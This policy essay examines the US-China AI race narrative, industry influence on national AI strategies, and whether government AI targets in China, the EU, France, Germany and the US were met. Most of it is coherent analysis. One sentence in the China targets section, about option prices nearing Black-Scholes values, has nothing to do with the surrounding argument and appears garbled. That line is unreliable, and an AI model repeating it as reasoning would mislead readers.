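Much of the dispute about the race narrative is about whether that number is nearer to 3 or 5. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks it is high, and has written that "the free world's very survival is at stake". Arbel and Tokson think it is low, because AI has no finish line and knowledge leaks. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Competitors learned where to look just by seeing that the method worked. Arbel and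 Tokson concede that some leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, where the advantage lies in factories and craft knowledge.

Self-improving AI is the hardest case for Arbel and Tokson, because it could quickly widen a small lead. They doubt that it would, given diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which also opposes racing, describes AI coding agents as arguably an early stage of self-improvement. If that is right, the value of winning may be rising, which would make careful language less useful as a remedy.

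### The reply that the competition is real

Defenders of a competitive policy say the critics have cause and effect backwards. The 2021 commission wrote that the United States had to win an AI competition that was "intensifying strategic competition with China", which implies that the strategic competition came first. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere". Vice President Vance worried that if Americans paused, they could find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.".

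Aschenbrenner adds that being ahead allows a country to be cautious. He writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of its lead to make AI safe, which a country level with its rival cannot do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the plan assumes China would not attack first and that an American government with a lead would choose to use it for safety.

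The dates support the defenders on one point, since Chinese officials were planning to become world leaders in AI, and American officials were worrying about it, years before the White House described AI as a race in the first line of a strategy. But countries can compete without treating the competition as a race. Germany and Japan compete in cars, for example, and neither government argues that it must drop safety rules to avoid losing everything.

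Ó hÉigeartaigh argues more narrowly in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the narrative of a race to build superintelligence and turn it into lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", including technology companies (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the related argument that the race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

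Others make the self-fulfilling argument but add little evidence for it. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that China also hears American rhetoric, and considers what might follow if its leaders accepted the premise. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, contributors to a Cambridge essay collection warn that the framing could become self-fulfilling. Arbel and Tokson write that policymakers "might unwittingly construct" a threat. These warnings are reasonable, but none of them identifies a decision that Chinese officials made because Americans had talked of a race.

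### Whether China is racing

Chinese policy documents mostly treat AI as something to spread through the economy, a policy known as diffusion. China's main planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what the technology can do for its goals "five years from now".

Funding levels support the same conclusion. The Chinese AI company Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, a step Transformer considers necessary for a serious state project to build AGI.

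Caution is warranted because a secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The 2017 plan is also openly competitive. It aims for a "first-mover advantage" and tells officials to "firmly seize the strategic initiative".

It is also unclear why China prefers diffusion. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says the policy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and fewer advanced chips. If the shortage of chips is the main reason, China may be holding back only because it has to, and its aims could change once its own chips improve. But if Chinese leaders simply want AI for factories and hospitals, they would use extra chips for those too. The published plans fit both accounts. The government's use of its first large surplus of advanced chips would help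 show which is right, since a state that wanted to win a race to AGI would give a large share of them to one or two laboratories.

On present evidence, China is competing hard in AI but does not seem to be in the particular race that American officials describe. This is a problem for the strongest version of the self-fulfilling argument, because almost a decade of American warnings about losing to China has not clearly drawn China into that race.

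### Whether the narrative has locked policy in

A weaker version of the argument is that talk of a race might close off choices in the United States even if China never joins in. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies use the language of national security to produce a "Regulation Sacrifice", in which they give up domestic rules for speed. International agreements shrink to statements of principle for the same reason.

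The narrative survived the change from Biden to Trump, who agreed on little else about AI, but the two presidents drew opposite conclusions from it. Biden's officials thought that winning meant denying China advanced chips. Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and some of his officials say that winning means getting the world to depend on American technology. Because the narrative can justify both banning and selling the same product, it does not commit a government to either, though it has determined the kind of reason that officials give.

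Events in late 2026 suggest that policy can still change. In November, Reuters reported that Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In December, according to Reuters, the White House said that six large companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These commitments are voluntary, and Trump's condition about China shows that the race still limits how much regulation he will accept.

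A company that believes in the race can evidently still slow down, at least for a few weeks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. On the same day, The Next Web reported, OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

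The most durable result of the sequence may be the lock-in that American chip controls, rather than a narrative, produced in China. Washington could lift the controls quickly, but China would still have the factories, suppliers and engineers it has acquired to do without American chips.

Softer language would also do little by itself to reassure either side, because a government that meant to race would have good reason to deny it. The important quantity in the example above is p, each government's estimate of the chance that the other will race. Inspections or shared monitoring of large computing centres could lower p much more than a speech could. Before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan argued in a piece for the think tank CNAS that any agreement would need verification instead of trust. They expected the summit to disappoint the laboratory leaders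 who wanted a coordinated slowdown.

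## Who writes the narratives and who gains from them

Since at least 2017, American technology companies have warned officials about a race with China. A government that believes the warning is likely to buy more from these companies and regulate them less. Critics conclude that national AI strategies serve the industry more than the public.

Critics argue that governments adopt the industry's account of AI and therefore favour AI companies through subsidies, public contracts and light regulation. They say this leads governments to neglect other aims, such as doing without AI where it causes harm or nobody needs it.

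To show that an industry has captured a policy, a critic has to show that officials would have chosen a different policy without the industry's influence, and that the public would have been better off under that other policy. Showing that companies gained is not enough, because governments often benefit companies that never asked for anything, as when a new road brings customers to a shop.

### What the critics argue

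The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that wants tighter control of large AI companies, argued in 2025 that talk of AGI makes the industry's plans look inevitable. Companies that keep predicting AGI can keep raising money for data centres, which only a handful of firms can afford. The prediction also gives them an excuse for the harm data centres cause. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who dismissed the damage to the climate because people aren't organised well enough to solve climate change anyway. By that reasoning, AGI is the better bet, so the country should build more data centres.

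The argument is hard to refute, because AI Now treats warnings about AI as promotion too. If a company's promise of cures and a critic's fear of extinction both help the industry, so does almost any strong claim about the technology. AI Now also wrote that the mythology of AGI "masks the shallowness of today's AI models", which was debatable in 2025 and is a poor description of current models. A government that adopted the industry's forecast may therefore have adopted a largely correct one, but a correct forecast of what AI can do doesn't settle who should own it or pay for it.

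Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow innovation, and the lead makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions because the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months, clear rules can encourage investment by reducing uncertainty, and unregulated AI gives adversaries better tools for attack. In Abiri's account, deregulation survives because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

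Even if Abiri is right about the policy, officials may have adopted it by mistake, without help from lobbyists. Abiri also describes a comparable argument among leaders in Beijing, where American AI companies have little influence, so rivalry between states can evidently produce the argument without their help.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) presents the option of refusing AI most clearly. It compares a text by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, with one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible, and one by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms. DAIR's researchers treat turning down a harmful system as an ordinary choice, even when engineers could build it. Governments sometimes make that choice too. The European Union's AI Act, which is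 a law and not a strategy, bans a few uses outright, including some forms of social scoring.

### Authors with a stake

The simplest way for an industry to influence a strategy is to write it. The US National Security Commission on AI, which Schmidt chaired, had 15 members, including senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's cloud business. Its 2021 final report recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers, as Transformer recounts. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the same four companies a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

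This is a less clear case of authors rewarding themselves than it looks. The Pentagon had been trying to buy commercial cloud services on a large scale since 2017, before the commission existed, and these four companies were the obvious American suppliers. They would probably have won the work even if four professors had sat on the commission in their place.

The British government asked one person from the industry, Matt Clifford, to write its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, a firm that invests in start-ups, including AI companies. In January 2025 the government said it would take forward all 50 of his recommendations.

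The government's acceptance of every recommendation could mean that an investor dictated policy, or that a government looking for economic growth hired someone who would recommend what it already wanted. Ministers chose Clifford and set his task. Evidence of his influence would have to come from recommendations that departments opposed before the report and accepted afterwards.

American states have used committees to write reports on AI. According to *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of these reports, industry seems to have played the most central role in most of them, followed by government and academics. New Jersey's committee recommended that the state "should prioritize underserved communities", but it described its own contributors as members of state government, academia and the private sector.

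### Ten thousand comments on one plan

The best documentary evidence comes from the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, because the White House invited comments beforehand and published 10,068 of them. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the people who wrote or signed them ranged from OpenAI's Sam Altman to Paul McCartney.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) used a Google language model to sort the comments. It counted 16 from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and venture capital firms, and 9,318 from everyone else, including individuals, universities and trade associations. Carvão is a former IBM executive who invests in start-ups, and both IBM and Google had sent comments. People chose for themselves whether to write, so the collection is not the representative snapshot of American opinion that the paper describes.

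The researchers discarded another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One of these said that AI "has no place in the future of America". That is a clear opinion on what the country should do with AI, but it does not help anyone develop it, and it would not have fitted any of the study's six categories of opinion. A further 463 comments stayed in the analysis with one label instead of two. Many of their writers described AI as theft from artists, and some wanted to halt its development. If White House officials also read the comments for constructive suggestions, they would have excluded the option of not using AI before anyone argued against it.

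The IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, compared the comments of 755 organisations with the finished plan. The table combines its findings with requests that Transformer and Carvão and colleagues quote:

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Universities, Amazon, Google and many others | Included |
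| More electricity for data centres | Many organisations | Included, with faster permits and looser environmental rules |
| Federal override of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, venture investors | Partly: agencies may limit funding to states with strict rules |
| Freer use of copyrighted work to train AI | OpenAI | Not mentioned |
| Protection of copyrighted work | Nearly all individuals, numerous organisations | Not mentioned |
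| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Absent |
| Guardrails on high-risk uses | Many organisations | Almost entirely absent |

Companies did well out of this, but they did not get everything they wanted. The White House also included ideas that few organisations had raised, such as a campaign against "woke AI". The IAPP counts the pressure on states among these ideas, which is only partly right. Withholding money may have been the administration's own method, but several companies had asked the federal government to stop states from making their own AI rules.

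The plan's silence on copyright also affects the two sides of the dispute differently. AI companies can keep training their models while the courts decide, whereas an artist who objects has to sue. In a speech launching the plan, President Trump said that copyright enforcement should not hold innovation back.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a computer analysis, using topic modelling to compare the comments with the plan. It found that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about how AI would affect their lives, and the plan reflects those concerns less.

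Part of this resemblance may come from the kind of document. Company lawyers and White House staff both write about frameworks and infrastructure, while an illustrator writes about losing work. A topic model would group the lawyers with the staff even if they disagreed on every policy. Comparing the plan with submissions from civil liberties groups, which also employ policy lawyers, would help separate shared aims from shared vocabulary.

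### Who was echoing whom

A match between a company's letter and the plan is weak evidence of influence if the company was repeating what the government had already said. Before the companies wrote in, Trump's order of January 2025 had set the goal to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". When officials then asked for comments, they said they wanted to ensure that burdensome rules "do not hamper private sector AI innovation", according to NITRD, the federal office that collected the replies.

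Anyone who wants something from a government has a reason to present it as what the government already wants. Google used the order's own words to welcome the goal of dominance. Washington Technology's *Inside industry's wishlist for a new national AI strategy* (2025) noted that many of industry's requests fitted the administration's pro-industry stance, and quoted OpenAI's statement that it "agrees with the Trump Administration" about AI's benefits.

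OpenAI's comment is an extreme example. It mentions China more than 30 times and, according to Transformer, invokes it in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as its reason for building data centres faster, getting federal agencies to use more AI and relaxing copyright. Some of these links are plausible, since data centres do affect how much AI a country can run. But because OpenAI used the same reason to support every proposal, that reason probably wasn't why it made them.

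Suppose a company asks for 20 measures and the government adopts 15, a success rate of 75%. If officials had already announced 12 of those 15, only eight requests were still open, and the company won three of them, or 37.5%. A consumer group also asks for 20 measures and gets ten, a success rate of 50%. If officials had already announced four of those ten, the group won six of its 16 open requests, which is also 37.5%. Nobody seems to have corrected for earlier announcements in this way for the Action Plan.

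The lower overall rate would still matter to the consumer group's members, who got less of what they wanted. But the election that brought the administration to power would explain the lower rate, not the lobbying that followed.

### Jobs, contracts and campaign money

Transformer's May 2026 investigation examines whom companies employed and what they were paid, as well as what companies wrote. It draws on *When the Chips Are Down*, a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. Ó hÉigeartaigh's earlier work on the race narrative also appears at length in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, and Abiri cites it. The claim that the industry promotes the race for its own benefit therefore has fewer independent sources than a reader might think.

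Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, two of the organisations Transformer describes as shaping President Biden's chip controls. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. These disclosures make Transformer's account of the Biden years more credible. But a foundation concerned about catastrophic risks from AI may want readers to distrust a narrative that companies use against safety rules.

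The Trump administration's advisers had closer ties to companies. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office behind the Action Plan, had been a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. David Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI.

Such careers give officials friends in the industry and sometimes a financial interest in it, but they don't show where an official's opinions came from. Kratsios was already promoting American leadership in AI as a White House adviser in 2018, before he worked for Scale. One network of advisers also replaced another when the presidency changed hands, which suggests that presidents may choose advisers who share their views at least as often as advisers change a president's mind.

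Defence contracts provide the most direct financial motive. Executives from Palantir and Scale urged Washington to spend more on military AI because of China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though this was well short of the fivefold increase that Schmidt's commission had recommended. Scale received a $249 million deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, which is the most they could pay. The Pentagon might also have wanted these companies' products without a race.

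Political donations from the technology industry are hard to interpret. Six technology companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, which raised $239 million in total. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched in August 2025, raised over $100 million. Its organisers oppose policies that would help China overtake the United States in AI. The fund started a month after the Action Plan came out, so it cannot have influenced that plan, though it may affect the next one.

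Some evidence comes from the lobbyists themselves. Responsible Statecraft, the magazine of a think tank that favours a less militarised American foreign policy, reports Andreessen as saying that when he brings up China, policymakers turn from regulation to beating the Chinese. In the same article, Hashim says lobbyists talk about China "because it works". Both are testimony that the narrative influences policymakers, not only that lobbyists benefit from it. However, people who persuade for a living tend to overestimate how persuasive they are, and Hashim infers success from the fact that lobbyists keep trying.

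In 2017, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch". The episode, which Transformer takes from the New Yorker, is some of the best evidence that a company used the race with China to ask for subsidies, and also evidence that officials don't always believe such claims.

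In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His stated objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He may have had other reasons in private, but the public record doesn't show that the argument about China was decisive.

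### How much say the public had

Industry influence matters more when others lack a comparable chance to be heard, and most of the national strategies that Faveri and Bhasin coded do not encourage public consultation.

Governments that do consult the public may leave little time to use the answers. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares consultations on AI in the United States, Australia and Colombia, and concludes that policymakers are not really listening to citizens. Colombia's science ministry asked for comments on its AI roadmap on 29 January 2024, stopped taking them on 6 February and released the final version on 12 February. Six days gave officials time to correct mistakes, but hardly enough to rethink the plan. American officials took about four months to report on a consultation about open AI models.

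All three governments relied heavily on their own websites to reach people. A nurse whose hospital is about to install an AI system probably won't hear of a consultation announced there, while a company that employs someone to watch those websites will hear of it on the first day.

The narrative of inevitability can make this worse. *Regulating AI* found that the American state committees assumed AI would spread through society and called for rapid action, which conflicted with their commitment to include more people. Consultation takes time, and officials who think they have none will ask whoever can answer fastest. Often that means companies, which seldom say the technology is optional. Officials who believe AI is inevitable could therefore hear few challenges to that belief, even if no company intended this.

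Ethical language in a strategy, such as a promise to put people first, is not evidence that affected people can influence decisions. Tran (2026) makes this point in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on AI sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. Tran also cites a finding by the political economist Daniel Mügge that, in EU debates on the subject, independence and competitiveness have generally counted for more than citizens' own control. A European company that replaces an American supplier may strengthen Europe without giving workers any more power to question an algorithm.

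### Why benefit does not prove capture

AI companies want different things from governments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that AMD's Lisa Su agreed the most advanced chips should stay under export controls but saw an opportunity in spreading American technology abroad. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided". Each position suits the company that holds it, since AMD and Nvidia sell chips, while Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese laboratories that also want them.

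The comments on the Action Plan contain more such disputes. Meta opposed export controls on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on sending powerful models to countries outside the American alliance. Andreessen Horowitz objected to rules based on "speculative fear". Anthropic wrote that if AI systems pose critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems" for those risks. In a passage Abiri quotes from the same submission, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment. Both quotations are accurate, so the company's critics and defenders could each cite the submission.

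These disagreements count against the idea that "the industry" dictates particular policies, because any decision on chips disappoints some companies. But they are compatible with a broader form of the critique. Carvão and colleagues found that technology companies generally emphasized American leadership, national security and innovation, and that most wanted little regulation. A government could hear these companies debate how to win without hearing anyone question whether the country should be racing.

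Many advocates of the race are also sincere, as far as anyone can tell. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an essay calling for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy to beat China, then launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. Someone who believed the essay would have made the same investments as someone who wrote it to advertise the fund, so the profits don't show whether he was sincere.

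Sincerity matters less to the critique than either side tends to assume. If a lobbyist persuades an official to change a policy, the lobbyist had influence whether or not the argument was honest. Sincerity does affect the remedy, because disclosure rules can expose a hidden financial interest but do little about a shared belief.

Security officials may not have needed companies to persuade them. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025), a review of academic and policy writing, attributes the cold war framing mainly to the belief among state actors and policy commentators that AI matters to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. If that is right, companies sometimes supplied language for a policy that defence officials already wanted. The two influences can also reinforce each other, because a company that repeats an official's fears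 gives the official an expert to quote.

Governments also depend on companies for knowledge. The people who know most about training the largest models work for the firms that train them, and a minister who ignored them would write a worse strategy. *China's AI Policies*, an undated draft, cites research on green industries which found that governments tend to let industry lead when a few firms dominate a market and the technology is uncertain. AI in the United States fits both conditions. A government in this position may follow industry's advice because it has no way to check it. Public institutes that test AI models can reduce this dependence, and Anthropic's submission supported keeping the American institute.

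A policy that enriches companies may also be good for everyone else. Cheaper electricity or better-trained workers would help many people who own no shares in AI companies. The critique is strongest where companies benefit at the public's expense, as when a government waives environmental rules for a data centre that employs few local people. It is also stronger where voters want something else, as when most American voters told pollsters they preferred stricter AI rules to keeping ahead of China.

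### Evidence that would show influence

The text-reuse test for copying between governments would also work for companies. A researcher could search a strategy for unusual wording that first appeared in a company's submission, after removing every phrase the government had used earlier. For the Action Plan, most of the material is available. The think tank IFP has used AI to extract recommendations from all 10,068 submissions and put them in a public database. The strongest evidence would be a match on an unusual threshold or legal definition that only one company had proposed.

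Changes between drafts would be even better evidence, because they show what officials intended before anyone objected. California came close to providing this. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested, and invited feedback. Comparing the draft with the final version shows what changed but not who asked for it, because the working group promised not to publish individual responses. For the Action Plan, the White House published the comments but no draft.

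Influence is easiest to see when a company wins something that the government had previously refused. A likely example is Nvidia's H20 chip, which the company designed for the Chinese market under earlier export controls. The Trump administration restricted the chip as well in April 2025. In July it decided to let sales resume, which angered national security experts in Washington, as Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes. It later planned to take 15% of the revenue from such sales. Officials' existing beliefs can't explain this outcome, since they had restricted the chip only three months before the reversal.

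Besides facing lobbying from Nvidia, the administration was negotiating over trade with Beijing at the time. Sacks also argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to develop its own. Records of who met whom between April and July, and of what the Commerce Department advised, could help show how much each of these mattered.

The White House published the Action Plan that same month, and it emphasized export controls more than most commenters had. Nvidia got the decision it wanted although the plan favored the opposite approach, so a study that only compared companies' requests with the plan's text would have counted this as a defeat for the company.

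## Promised results checked against targets and audits

If national AI strategies fulfil themselves, the outcomes they describe should happen more often than they otherwise would. Many governments put numbers and dates in their strategies, so anyone can check whether those outcomes happened. It is harder to explain why one happened, because a strategy can cause an outcome, forecast it correctly or share a cause with it.

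### China's industry targets

In its 2017 plan, the Chinese government aimed for a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and over 1 trillion in 2030, according to ChinAI Archive's *The Plan*. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, put the 2025 figure at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, as reported in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). That is more than three times the 2025 target, and it passes the 2030 target five years early.

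Some of this success may come from how officials count the industry. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) cites a research institute under Li's ministry that gives the same total but calls it the AI industry, without the word "core". The institute attributes 55% of that total to applications. The 2017 plan has a separate, much larger target for "related" industries, so officials could raise the core figure by moving some applications from that category into the core one. Without any applications, the total would be about 540 billion yuan, above the 2025 target but about half the 2030 one.

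City figures are even harder to interpret. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan. That would be 46% of the national total, with only 54% for the rest of the country, including Beijing, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. Shanghai probably defines the AI industry more broadly than the ministry.

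Chinese planners did not forecast this result, since output reached three times their target. Growth of about 22% a year would have taken the industry from its 2020 target to its 2025 target, but the ministry's institute reports growth of 40% in 2025. Option prices had moved towards those given by the Black-Scholes formula, whereas output went straight past the planners' figure.

A better explanation is a common cause, generative AI, which created demand in China and elsewhere that hardly anyone foresaw in 2017. The plan probably helped Chinese firms meet that demand, but the pilot-zone studies can't show how much, because the ministry picked promising cities for the zones.

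The planners also wanted major breakthroughs in basic AI theory by 2025, but set no numerical target for them. ChinAI Archive reports that China has made substantial progress in commercial applications, patents and talent, but that fundamental research and advanced chips remain difficult.

### A European target met and an aim missed

In 2018 the European Commission wanted public and private investors in the EU to put €20 billion into AI by the end of 2020, and then €20 billion a year for a decade. They met the 2020 target, according to Belga News Agency's *EU lags behind leading nations in AI investments*. The investment was meant to make the EU a global leader, but the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, reported in 2024 that the investment gap with the United States had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

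The Commission and the auditors disagree about whether it kept its promises about its own budget. It almost reached its target of €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. The auditors found that it fell €600 million short of its €2 billion target for the next two years because the EU's main research programme started late (Science|Business, *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find*, 2024). The European Commission (2024) replied that it had beaten its plan by mobilising more than €3 billion in those two years.

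The Commission's figure is more than twice the auditors' €1.4 billion, perhaps partly because the Commission counts money offered in calls for proposals and looks for AI in every field of research. A medical project that uses some machine learning could therefore count as AI spending.

The money also led to few patent applications. Researchers filed 0.65 for every €10 million the EU spent on AI in its previous research programme, compared with 0.87 for the programme as a whole. In one cybersecurity project for self-driving cars, the plan for using the results grew from eight pages to 117, but nothing reached the market.

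The Commission's strongest causal claim is that its 2018 plan led to the adoption of 23 national strategies. This is plausible, because the plan asked for them by a deadline, but a government can publish a strategy without changing anything in its economy.

Officials may simply have forecast the €20 billion correctly, as investors worldwide were putting more money into AI. The EU's strategy failed to achieve leadership, at least as measured by investment.

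### What France paid for

France has the most detailed accounts, thanks to its national audit body. Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) compares what the state planned to spend in the first phase of its strategy, from 2018 to 2022, with what it committed:

| Area | Planned (€ million) | Committed (€ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 445 | 588 |
| Defence and security | 410 | 366 |
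| Public services and data | 154 | 204 |
| Business | 390 | 114 |
| University courses below doctoral level | 128 | 0 |
| Total | 1,527 | 1,272 |

These figures are approximate, because officials had great difficulty reconstructing them for the auditors.

For the second phase, the government announced €1.5 billion of state money in 2021 and eventually budgeted €1.055 billion. By June 2025 it had committed €830 million and paid out €289 million. The main aim was to spread AI through the economy, yet the scheme to help businesses adopt AI received €10 million, or 1% of the budget. The auditors concluded that the hoped-for acceleration had not happened.

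Research and start-ups did much better. About two-thirds of the second-phase budget went to research and higher education. France rose from 13th to fifth in one international AI index between September 2024 and September 2025, and the number of French AI start-ups has doubled since 2021 to more than 1,000.

This contrast is unusually informative because the same government promised both results. France advanced in research, where the state spent heavily, but lagged in business adoption, where it spent little. If an official vision could spread AI among businesses without much money, French businesses should have shown some sign of it. The comparison is imperfect, since France already had excellent mathematicians and a state can fund a laboratory more easily than it can change how small businesses operate. But the pattern suggests that the strategy helped cause the progress in research, mainly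 through its funding, and failed on business adoption.

The strategy also changed in response to generative AI, which French officials had not anticipated when they designed the second phase. After ChatGPT appeared, they made generative AI a priority and cut other programmes, including research clusters, whose planned funding fell from €450 million to €360 million. A researcher who read only the revised strategy might wrongly conclude that officials had foreseen the technology.

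France had come close to this technology earlier. BigScience, a research project, produced a language model called Bloom that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3. The auditors say that nobody turned it into a product like ChatGPT because the project lacked strong management, enough money and a group of companies to develop it further.

Some adoption happened without official support. Garcia-Gonzalez, El Issami and colleagues (2026), who inspected AI use for the French state, report that up to 40% of public employees may be using AI on their own initiative, outside any rules. The strategy's second phase did not prioritise AI in public services, and the auditors found that the administration was behind. The employees seem to have adopted AI because they found it useful.

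The French government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (February 2025) credited the strategy with making France an AI champion and said that over €2.5 billion had gone into research and technology since 2018. The auditors' figures add up to about €2.1 billion committed by June 2025, and less than that paid. The original plan for the first phase and the final budget for the second add up to €2.582 billion, so the government may have counted planned spending as money already invested.

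### Germany's pledge

In its 2018 strategy the German government pledged about €3 billion for AI by 2025, and in 2020 it raised this to €5 billion. Stanford HAI counts only $505 million in German public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024.

Germany's pledge also covers research grants and professorships, which a count of contracts leaves out, so the count doesn't show that Germany broke its promise. The same source lists $320 million in French contracts, a small fraction of what the French auditors found. If contracts made up the same share of spending in both countries, Germany would have committed about €3.3 billion, but this estimate is unreliable because the two governments may divide their money between grants and contracts very differently. Judging fairly whether Germany kept its promise would require accounts like the French ones.

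Contracts from 2024 alone make up about 40% of the German total and 28% of Britain's $1.6 billion. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 explains this late surge better than strategies from years earlier do, although the slow French payments show that strategy money can also arrive late.

### The American promise to remove barriers

The main promise in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) depended largely on what the government itself did. The plan's first group of policies begins with a section called "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation". Construction Dive quotes the White House as writing that the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warned in *White House Releases Action Plan Outlining America's Path to Global AI Leadership* that it was unclear how many of the recommendations the government would carry out.

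In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump issued an order on voluntary testing that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and a related model, Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both from public use. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July.

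This chronology comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. *The Many Open Questions* (2026), his article in the legal publication Lawfare, also calls the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning licensing in practice if not in law. Both articles give Conner's view, but others reached a similar one. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), from the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned that the new limits threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals.

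Just Security pointed out that the June order does not create a licensing system, and that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority. That is a good objection to calling the order a licensing law, but a company deciding when to release a powerful model also has to consider what happened to Anthropic. Two weeks after the export controls, a government request was enough to limit OpenAI's release. For the most powerful models, the administration has therefore put up a barrier that did not exist when it promised to remove barriers. The government has not published the testing framework, so outsiders cannot say exactly which models it covers.

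Other parts of the promise have had different results. The administration has left open models alone, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). State legislatures passed a record number of AI bills in 2025 while federal policy moved towards deregulation, Stanford HAI reports. That December, Trump signed an order to curb state AI laws.

*Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that technology companies had "bet heavily" on Trump's hands-off approach, and that by late June some were yearning for the kind of regulation they had under Joe Biden. This counts against the expectations mechanism, because rich and well-informed people acted on an official description of the future and it still didn't come true. The government changed course when a model alarmed it. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute,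 described the June order as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with serious national security risks.

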